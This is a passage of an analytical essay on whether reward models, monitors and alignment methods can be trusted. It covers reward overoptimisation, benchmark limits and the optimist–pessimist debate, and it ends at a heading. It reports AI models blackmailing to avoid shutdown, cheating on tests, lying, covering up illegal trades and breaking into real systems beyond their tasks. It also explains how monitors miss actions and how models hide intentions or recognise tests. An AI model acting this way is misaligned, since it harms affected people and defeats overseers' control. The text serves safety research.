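This reward model would be about 98 percent accurate on a held-out test, because it gets a pair wrong only if exactly one of the two answers is overrated, which happens in about 2 percent of pairs. The same model wrote the test examples and the n candidates, so the examples represent the candidates perfectly, but not the answers picked from them, because choosing the highest score also selects for the reward model's mistakes.

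Rarer faults are harder to find and still matter when the reward model picks from many candidates. If it overrates one answer in 10,000, a test of 1,000 pairs has only about an 18 percent chance of including such an answer, but a pick from 10,000 candidates will be bad 63 percent of the time. Keeping bad picks below 5 percent with n candidates requires the share of overrated answers to be below about 0.05/n. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 60n test answers, none of them overrated, or 6,000 answers for best-of-100.

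The example assumes that overrated answers are equally common for every prompt, which is the worst way to spread them. Suppose they instead make up half of the answers to 2 percent of prompts and never occur elsewhere. They are still 1 percent of all answers, but best-of-100 now gives a bad pick for only 2 percent of prompts. An owner should therefore report both how many errors there are and how they cluster.

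### How far a reward model can be pushed

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how optimisation against a reward model affects the quality of answers. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, held out 10 percent for testing, and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

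They compared the gold score with how far the optimised model had moved from the original, using KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ more. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

- Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
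- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α means a faster initial rise, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so a developer who goes twice as far as the peak gets answers no better than the original model's. With reinforcement learning, the curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

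Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. If a proxy's score is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error, the average true score always rises with the proxy score, though by less. For example, if the errors have a third of the variance of the true scores, the true score rises by an average of three-quarters of a point for each extra point of proxy score. A decline requires another kind of error, such as the rare, very large ones in the best-of-n example, or answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues thought unfamiliar answers were the main cause.

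Some of the experiment's results favour held-out testing. Larger proxies and more training data generally gave higher gold scores, and there was weak evidence that proxies with equally good held-out results were equally robust to optimisation, regardless of size. A better held-out result therefore probably did indicate a more robust reward model. However, the researchers needed the gold scores to find where they peaked, and a real developer would have to pay people for fresh judgements instead. The experiment also left out human labelling errors, and the language models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

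Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, so the 500-fold increase in M raised that square root by only about 40 percent. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

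Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit in a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average improvement can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), more optimisation can't be relied on to improve the answers and may make them worse. A developer therefore needs to know how much data the reward model learned from, as well as its accuracy, before deciding how hard to optimise against it. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because log M without the square root fitted some of the results about equally well. The gold model also still stood in for people, so nobody has yet confirmed the rule with human preferences.

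### What an average hides

The third premise, that safety depends on average accuracy, fails most obviously for monitors. If 300 of every million actions an agent takes are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.97 percent accurate but misses every harmful action. Researchers therefore report the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately.

The direction of a reward model's errors matters. The model in the best-of-n example overrated 1 percent of answers. Suppose another model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives the lowest score to 1 percent of good ones. Its held-out accuracy is also about 98 percent, but with 100 candidates it will nearly always choose a good answer. At worst, it will sometimes choose the second-best answer instead of the best.

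*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves related results for reinforcement learning. Training mostly favours answers that score above the model's current average, so a wrong score below that average usually does little harm. Some errors even help. In one simulation, the correct scores were 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre answer and −1 for every other answer. The model was initially more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one, and training with the correct scores left it stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, the model learned to write the best one without that delay.

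Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong scores for answers the model hardly ever writes make little difference. This guarantee weakens exponentially with the length of training, so it offers limited reassurance about rare faults. Best-of-n sampling with a large n has no such protection, because it searches for rare answers with high scores.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that scores the best answer 0.501 and the worst 0.500 can rank every answer correctly and still give the training algorithm almost no signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the answers a model is likely to write all get similar scores. Reducing the variance of those scores to a thousandth raises their lower bound on training time tenfold. In an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model,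 a reward model with perfect rankings but small gaps improved the language model more slowly than several less accurate reward models did.

A reward model that improves answers slowly mostly wastes computing time, so this result matters more for usefulness than for safety. Razin and colleagues add that more accurate reward models are usually less prone to reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the answers. In longer runs with imperfect reward models, the true quality of the answers levelled off sooner and could then fall. A developer who picks the reward model with the fastest gains in a short run may therefore get worse results in a long one.

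### What benchmark scores predict

Whether held-out accuracy predicts results in use depends on the use and has to be tested. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on nearly 1,900 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench, which compared answers in pairs. Some of the drop probably comes from the format. A reward model that gets 90 percent of pairs right would score the correct answer above all three wrong ones only 73 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

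The overall score also averages results on very different skills. The second-best model in the published ranking scored 76.7 overall, with 95.8 on safety but only 37.2 on following precise instructions, such as answering without using the letter u. An owner who relied on the overall score would miss this weakness.

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, and the models' benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. This is good evidence for trusting held-out accuracy when comparing reward models for light use, though it doesn't show that any of them would still work when picking from 500 answers.

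The benchmark was much less predictive for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but suitable reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 did about equally well. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model had a different base model from the language model or was trained on different kinds of prompts, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. The researchers conclude that good benchmark scores are necessary for successful RLHF but "not sufficient".

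Shang and colleagues found an even weaker relationship. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with how much the language models improved, as judged by a separate reward model. The correlation was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Ignoring errors that their theory identifies as harmless usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

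Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite effects. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain their judgements in words before giving a verdict, and whose scores on three benchmarks were within a point of each other. The researchers used each to train a copy of the same language model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One copy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, while the other's performance collapsed.

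Lai and colleagues suspected that the reward model behind the collapse often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The better answer is kind and also uses bullet points, and a reward model may choose it because of the bullet points. A language model can learn to exploit this mistake by adding bullet points to everything. On one benchmark, 59 percent of this reward model's correct verdicts had explanations that didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 40 percent for the other reward model.

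With only two reward models, the comparison can't prove that bad reasons caused the collapse. Another language model wrote most of the reference reasons and judged the matches, and a written explanation may not reflect how a reward model reached its verdict. But a further result counts against relying on accuracy. When the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to give correct verdicts, its accuracy rose slightly on all three benchmarks, while the share of correct verdicts with bad reasons rose by 7 to 9 points.

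### When a model trains on cases like the test

Developers can make an argument like the one from held-out accuracy about the trained model itself. They test the model on situations it hasn't seen, find good behaviour and conclude that it will behave well in general. This argument also assumes that the test examples are representative.

Anthropic tests its Claude models with fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe trying to stop this behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas they had generated. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well cut misbehaviour on the test from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with a larger set of these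 transcripts it fell to about 1 percent.

The test dilemmas were new to the model, so its improvement on them was held-out in the usual sense. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

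Another set of training data, very different from the test, consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test's, and it did better in an audit. Good behaviour in situations unlike the training data is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour in situations like it. The automated audits also have limits, since they cover a finite set of failures.

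In the same work, a reward model did badly in a new setting. When the researchers used scores from their RLHF reward model to choose transcripts, the trained model misbehaved more than when a language model judge chose them. They think the reward model wasn't well calibrated for situations in which an AI acts on its own. Most of the RLHF data used to align Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without such situations. A component can therefore lose accuracy when developers use it for a new purpose, even if nobody has optimised against it there.

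A model may also learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while users or the developer prefer ordinary for-loops. They trained the other on documents stating the reverse. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80 percent of programs and the second in 30 percent, the 50-point gap measures how strongly the model follows what it believes the grader rewards over what it believes users or the developer prefer.

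Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. In a test where finishing a task required breaking a promise, the late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, they applied the method to a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring, and the gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

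The evidence comes from one run of one model before safety training, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is in released models. But it reveals a problem that more accurate grading alone can't solve. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that optimises for the grader's approval can behave identically to one that pursues the developer's aims. Both would pass a held-out test, but only the second would be likely to keep behaving well once grading stopped.

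### How much better tests help

Better tests would not fully answer these objections, though an owner may argue that they would. Fresh test examples help if developers have tuned their models to the old ones. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, which may be a sign of such tuning. But new examples from the same source leave the same faults hidden. If a reward model overrates one answer in 10,000, a new test of 1,000 pairs will probably miss that fault too.

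Testers can also search deliberately for failures instead of sampling at random. Anthropic does this in some of its audits and advises caution about the failure rates it reports, because the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models the testers were working with. Such searches are good at finding faults but poor at measuring how common they are, so an owner also needs random samples.

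Developers can refresh the reward model along with the test. In iterated RLHF, they periodically collect new comparisons of the current model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. With k rounds, the gold score at a total distance d becomes

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

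The peak is then k times as high and k times as far away, so four rounds would allow four times the improvement. In practice the improvement can't keep growing forever, and Gao and colleagues expected their formula to break down if the rounds became too short. Still, this is a good reason to prefer a reward model that developers keep updating over one they tested once and left alone.

Harder tests are another improvement. Zhou and colleagues asked reward models to pick the best of several answers as well as the better of two. For helpfulness, GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, scored 82 percent on pairs but 64 percent on lists, and list scores correlated more closely with performance in use. Even a test with lists can be much easier than real use. The reward model that overrates 1 percent of answers would score about 96 percent with four candidates and 85 percent with 16, but its pick from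 500 would almost always be bad.

The most effective change is to test the reward model on the trained model's own answers. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on answers from their language model and another only on a standard dataset, then tested both on each kind of answer:

| Reward model's training data | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on the standard dataset |
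|---|---|---|
| The language model's answers | 66% | 63% |
| The standard dataset | 59% | 76% |

The standard test would have led a developer to choose the second reward model. But reward models that did well on the standard dataset and poorly on the language model's own answers trained it poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. *Rufus-Air* reports a similar problem. One of the datasets it compared separated the scores of good and bad answers most clearly, but the reward model had trouble judging that dataset's complex instructions consistently during training.

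Testing the answers that optimisation selects also makes faults much easier to find. In the best-of-100 example, 63 percent of picks are bad, so a person who reads five has a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one bad answer. Among unselected answers, only 1 percent are overrated, so reading five would reveal the fault only 5 percent of the time.

The language model keeps changing during training, so the developer has to repeat tests of the reward model, and a good result halfway through doesn't guarantee a good one at the end. The developer also needs a way to identify bad answers without relying on the reward model. *Rufus-Air* tracked the reward model's scores on prompts kept out of training. This can show that higher scores carry over to new prompts, but a reward model that overrates bullet points will overrate them there too.

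A developer can also optimise less, for instance by stopping training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalising the language model for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as early stopping. Both work if the developer stops before quality peaks, and the most direct way to find out when it starts to fall is to have people regularly check the current model's answers.

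### Components that only filter

A monitor that only watches an agent faces far less optimisation than a reward model. If nobody trains the agent on the monitor's verdicts, nothing pushes its actions towards the monitor's mistakes. The monitor's miss rate in use should then be close to its held-out rate, as long as the agent and its tasks resemble those in the test. Held-out accuracy is then a fairly strong reason to trust the monitor, provided that the owner reports misses and false alarms separately.

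A filter can select for the harmful actions it misses if an agent can try another way after being blocked. Suppose a monitor misses 1 percent of harmful actions. If an agent makes 100 independent harmful attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent, just as in best-of-100 sampling. The chance is lower if the attempts closely resemble each other, but an agent or attacker who deliberately varies them comes closer to the independent case.

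A company that trains ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest alerts has selected partly for good behaviour and partly, without meaning to, for behaviour that the monitor misses. It can reduce this risk by checking the chosen version with a second monitor that it did not use in training or in choosing between versions.

The owner of a filter should report both the miss rate and the number of attempts an agent gets. If the owner ends a session after three blocked attempts, the chance that a harmful action gets through is about 3 percent, as long as the agent can't start a new session.

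## Whether success on today's models supports trust in stronger ones

Test results for a monitor or reward model apply to that component. Developers make a broader claim when they argue that RLHF and the methods they have since added to it will keep working on more capable models. Nobody can test models that don't exist yet, so the argument rests on the record of earlier ones. The dispute over whether these methods are adequate is therefore largely about how far that record applies to stronger models.

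### The case for provisional trust

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher who used to work at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, makes the optimistic case in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* The classic worry was that training AI systems hard on an imperfect target would give them goals that people don't share. He observes that models have become better at doing what their developers intend as companies have trained them harder. He says he isn't fully convinced, but he quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

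One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is an experiment by Apollo Research in which a language model traded shares for a company. Under pressure from its managers, the model traded illegally on a tip about a merger and then covered this up. Garriga-Alonso thinks it was guessing what the managers wanted, as an ambitious employee might. The rate of this behaviour fell almost to zero when the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged it, and rose to almost 100 percent when they encouraged it. If unclear instructions cause much of this misbehaviour, clearer instructions and more capable models should reduce it.

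Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes progress during 2025 in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Early that year, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning misbehaved so often that he wrote an internal memo about it. Later in the year, newer models did much better in automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike found that simple measures, such as adding some training examples, were very effective. He expects capabilities to grow continuously, which would let developers improve their safeguards along the way.

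David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Transformer reports that the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, and that he thinks current models are more aligned than he expected. By Bayes' rule, a change of that size requires evidence that is roughly 8 to 19 times as probable if AI doesn't cause extinction as if it does.

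Between them, the optimists argue that current methods have produced largely well-behaved models, that progress is gradual, and that developers can correct mistakes between generations. They conclude that the methods deserve provisional trust. Critics have challenged each premise.

### How good the record is

Leike acknowledges that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and that most of the early models he lists would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. His argument depends on developers having found and reduced these faults.

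Anthropic reported more serious incidents in 2026. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, such as one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

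An optimist can point out that these incidents happened under unusual conditions. In both sets of security tests, the models ran without their normal safeguards against hacking. In the four break-ins, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Such incidents also seem rare, since Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe as these four.

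But 4 in 481 million doesn't measure how often models misbehave when they get the chance, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for Claude to review them. In the UK institute's tests, where the model did have access, the rate was 21 percent. The search could also have missed some incidents. It found the four known ones again, but a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic's first, smaller search had overlooked a whole set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident.

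The improvement in audits may also be smaller than it looks. Leike reports that blackmail and similar behaviour fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) attributes that model's score of zero on Anthropic's alignment tests to its ability to recognise them. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. Leike responds that after Anthropic removed a dataset that had made the next model, Opus 4.5, suspicious of tests, that model showed both less test awareness and less misalignment. He concludes that awareness explains only a small part of the progress, though he can't speak for other companies' models.

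The strength of the record depends on what counts as success. If success means only that no model caused a catastrophe, every generation has succeeded, but the early models were too weak to cause one whatever methods their developers used. If success means good behaviour, the record is more informative but includes failures. It is good evidence that developers can reduce misbehaviour they know about, and much weaker evidence about misbehaviour they haven't found.

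### How much optimisation a reward can withstand

In an older online forum exchange, two people argued over whether RLHF was progress at all. The defender said it was, because its rewards could be optimised harder than earlier ones before producing unintended results. Researchers had previously written rewards for games such as Go and StarCraft, or had rewarded curiosity. Few of these would have held up under much optimisation in a setting where serious harm was possible.

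The critic replied that RLHF only gives a person a reward button to press, which is how people have always trained animals. The critic thought that getting it to work on large models took some real engineering but didn't change the underlying problem. The critic was more willing to call debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, an advance.

The defender asked whether RLHF and its successors could withstand anything close to the optimisation needed to automate most alignment research. This is a more useful question than whether an old idea can count as progress, which has little bearing on whether to trust it. Gao and colleagues' experiments offer a way to measure this, namely how far training can move a model before the true quality of its answers starts to fall. The two forum users could both have been right, because a new reward that holds up twice as far as an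 old one is better but still inadequate for a task that needs ten times as far.

Garriga-Alonso cites an encouraging result from Cundy and Gleave (2025), who trained probes to detect lies from a model's internal activity and then rewarded the model for answers the probes classified as honest. Lies fell from 25 to 5 percent. The researchers never updated the probes during training, yet the model didn't learn to evade them. A fixed reward can therefore stay reliable through a whole training run, although this result doesn't show how much more optimisation it could withstand.

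### When people can no longer check the work

Leike thinks developers are still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects improving a model to feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that when people can see misbehavior by reading a transcript, developers can keep adjusting the training until it stops. If nobody can tell whether the model misbehaved, developers don't know whether a change helped. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that once models are far beyond human ability, "lots of stuff starts breaking down."

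The record could even improve while reviewers miss more harmful outputs. Suppose two successive models each produce 100 harmful outputs in a test. Reviewers recognise 90 percent of the first model's but only 20 percent of the second's, which are harder to understand. The number of known problems falls from 90 to 20, while the number they miss rises from 10 to 80.

Garriga-Alonso's answer relies on the reasoning that models write down before they act. He argues that models aren't yet clever enough to hide a plot in that reasoning, and that nobody has seen them plotting to take over the world. This was a good reply when models did most of their difficult thinking in writing, but it is weaker now. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has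 found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can examine a model's internal activity instead. Hubinger suggests this might keep working on more capable models, because they may be better at faking good behavior in a test but aren't clearly better at doing so without thinking about the faking.

Leike argues instead that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. That model can then work on aligning superintelligence, and experts could check its work because it would be in their own field. Garriga-Alonso similarly expects each aligned model to help align the next. Greenblatt says that basic methods for extending human oversight with AI have worked better than he expected.

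This plan replaces one large step with several smaller ones, but it still depends on people spotting the researcher model's mistakes. Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers, and that alignment research is such a task, although he thinks parts of it can be measured. A reader of his post argued that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. *Returning to ARC* warns that many safety methods may similarly break down at about the same point, when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. If so, five methods that all work today may offer much less protection than five independent ones.

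### Whether mistakes will stay correctable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers can test their ideas only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing the systems' goals. Those ideas then have to work "on the first try" on a system that would succeed if it tried, they argue, because people would have no chance to learn from a mistake.

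Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They compare AI to genetically engineering people to be more intelligent. After many generations, the enhanced people could easily defeat everyone else, but society would have had many intermediate stages in which to notice problems and change course. They add that AI systems will pass through a stage in which, like Microsoft, they are hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Garriga-Alonso also doubts that any single new model will gain a decisive advantage, because new models need so much capital and progress has been so smooth.

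These are good reasons to doubt a sudden jump in ability, but a gradual rise need not bring a gradual series of visible failures. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people enslaving young dragons that obey until they are fully grown, so their slow growth gives the owners no useful warning. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether their rate of growth would matter. The story is not evidence about AI, but it shows that the optimists' argument also assumes that a model able to resist correction in some situations will do so while it is still weak enough to stop. So far, the evidence mostly supports this assumption, since models that misbehaved usually did so openly. But models are getting better at recognising tests, so it is less safe to assume that this will continue.

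Engineers outside software have built very reliable products through a long series of small changes. Littlewood and Strigini explain in their 1993 paper that this is convincing because each version differs only a little from the last and stays in use long enough to build its own record. AI companies give their models much less time. Leike's comparison covers Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November, with eight weeks between the last two. Littlewood and Strigini also cite evidence that some large software systems eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to make them less reliable as more. Leike worries about time, because AI has begun to automate AI research and capabilities may soon improve much faster.

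### What a method's record is worth

Even a perfect record over a few generations would support only a modest claim. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded every time. They assume that each use has the same unknown probability of success, p, and that the uses are independent. An observer with no prior knowledge treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ, so her probability of success next time is the average of p weighted by pⁿ:

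∫₀¹ pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

This result is called the rule of succession. After eight good generations of models, she should give the ninth a 90 percent chance of being good. To reach 99.9 percent, she would need to see 998 good generations in a row. If two of the eight had failed, the same reasoning would give 70 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on whether an incident like the ones in 2026 counts as a failure.

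The figure also falls quickly if the method has to work more than once. The chance that the next k generations all succeed is (n + 1) / (n + k + 1), which is only 53 percent for another eight. A plan in which each model helps align the next needs a long run of successes, unless people can catch and correct a failure partway.

Optimists may fairly object that they know more than this observer, because they understand something about why the methods work. But as with software testing, their case then depends mostly on the evidence for what they claim to know. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of such claims in their own field, where people had often praised a development method without much evidence that it worked.

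The formula's most disputed assumption is that the next case resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was often false even for ordinary software, and knew of no convincing measure of similarity. They asked, for example, whether building a system that lands an aircraft is similar to building one that carries out the pilot's commands in flight. To see how much the assumption matters, let s be the probability that the next model resembles the earlier ones in every way that affects alignment, and r the chance that the methods work if it doesn't. The probability of success is then

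s × (n + 1)/(n + 2) + (1 − s) × r

After eight successes, this gives:

| Chance that the next model is similar (s) | Success if r is 50% | Success if r is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 83% |
| 50% | 70% | 55% |
| 10% | 54% | 27% |

More successes on similar models barely raise the estimate of someone in the middle row. If r is 20 percent, a thousand good generations would raise it only from 55 to 60 percent. Optimists and pessimists who agree completely about the record can therefore disagree about the next model, and more successes won't settle their disagreement.

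Hubinger describes two ways stronger models could be harder to oversee than today's. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and the misaligned ones so far have been easy to catch, often because they wrote down their bad intentions. More capable models may hide such intentions better. He worries most about long reinforcement learning on tasks such as running a business for months. This training rewards acquiring resources and influence, and could produce a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well in training to protect them. When he wrote, companies had done little training of this kind.

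In a description of his research plans, Garriga-Alonso calls alignment solved "for models in the current paradigm" but says researchers must forecast what later systems will look like and solve their problems in advance. If so, a record of no observed failures on today's models can't by itself justify trust in later ones, and somebody also has to defend the forecast.

Much of the evidence on how well alignment training carries over to new situations is discouraging. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI at an intermediate stage of its training. The choice of documents made little difference in realistic tests of the model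 as a chatbot and an agent. The misaligned documents also did no lasting harm, which is somewhat reassuring. Kutasov and colleagues did find that some training carries over well, so the outcome depends on the type of training.

All of these studies compare different situations for existing models. Generalizing from a current model to a much more capable one could be easier or harder than that. But if training often fails to carry over between contexts within a single model, developers need a specific reason to expect it to carry over to a very different model.

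### Asking the other side for evidence

Barnett and colleagues, who founded an AI company that critics accuse of endangering the world, place the burden of proof on pessimists. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing systems, and they call a theory that only makes predictions about future ones "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that pessimists didn't expect today's language models to be so easy to make friendly, but later said this had always been compatible with their theory.

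Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a model's motives because developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning could make anyone look suspicious. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe so without specific evidence. The comparison would be closer if the office hired only people who brought cookies, because the cookies would then reveal little about anyone's generosity. They still wouldn't suggest poison. The pessimists' reply therefore weakens the optimists' evidence without providing any evidence that the model's motives are bad.

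Their main answer is that the evidence they expect would come too late. One reader of the essay argued that dangerous behaviour might not appear, or might be trivial to counter, until systems were very capable. The reader added that when researchers do demonstrate it earlier, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. This may well be true, but it can't establish how probable the danger is. An argument about what could happen depends on premises about how training works, and researchers can often check those on current models.

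Alex Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) disputes one argument that training would probably produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training for selfish reasons. Some pessimists had argued that many different goals would lead a model to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well sincerely. Turner, drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, applies the same reasoning to a network trained to add four-digit numbers. Vastly more functions fit the training examples and fail on new sums than fit both, so by that reasoning, the network should almost certainly fail, but in practice networks learn to add. Turner concludes that counting possibilities provides essentially no evidence that ordinary training plus RLHF will produce a schemer.

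Turner doesn't claim to have shown that alignment is easy, and he leaves out systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. When a reader asked about long reinforcement learning that rewards results, he agreed that it "could be a very bad idea". This is close to the danger that worries Hubinger most. As companies rely more on this kind of training, Turner's argument applies to less of what they do.

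Optimists can also shield their position from evidence. Barnett and colleagues describe blackmail, cheating and antisemitic outbursts by AI models as human behaviour, and therefore as evidence against alien motives. If good behaviour supports their view, and so does any bad behaviour a person might have shown, almost nothing a current model does could count against it. Another reader pointed out that a superintelligence with human motives could also be dangerous, since people want different things.

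### What each side could predict

Pessimism about AI alignment can be falsifiable. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the probability that misalignment would become catastrophic in each of three ways: 5 to 10 percent from training a model only to predict text, 10 to 15 percent from reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned character, and 20 to 25 percent from long training to achieve results in the world. Companies then trained much larger text predictors without the first problem appearing, and by late 2025 he had lowered that estimate to between 1 and 5 percent.

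His other two predictions are harder to test by watching released models. If the optimists are right, open misbehaviour should become rarer as models improve, but Hubinger expects the same, because misaligned models should get better at hiding. A further fall in blackmail would therefore barely favour either view. The two sides disagree about what researchers would find inside the models, and about how models would behave when they saw no sign of a test.

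Researchers could look for evidence on this disagreement in small models now. Hubinger recommends building "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to study the problem. They could train one to run a simulated business over a long period, then examine its internal activity for signs that it was only pretending to share its developers' goals. Suppose optimists give such an experiment a 5 percent chance of finding pretence and pessimists give it 40 percent. If the experiment finds pretence, someone who began undecided should become 89 percent confident in the pessimists' view. If it doesn't, she should become 61 percent confident in the optimists' view, and five independent experiments that find none would take her to about 91 percent. These experiments would still use small models, but they would test the mechanism that is supposed to cause trouble in large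 ones.

Optimists could also commit in advance to what would change their minds. Turner supports rules that require specific countermeasures if anyone observes an AI system seeking power on its own. Such a rule lets development continue before anyone settles who is right, but it does nothing if the system seeks power and nobody notices. Before relying on the rule, a company could train several models to seek power covertly and check how many its monitoring catches.

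## What a safety case requires its author to show

A safety case is a written argument for relying on a system. It states what the system must do and in what setting, presents the evidence, and explains why the evidence is enough. For example, if a company's monitoring catches most of the models that the company secretly trained to seek power, the company still has to explain why that result justifies relying on the monitoring in ordinary use.

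### Who has to make the case

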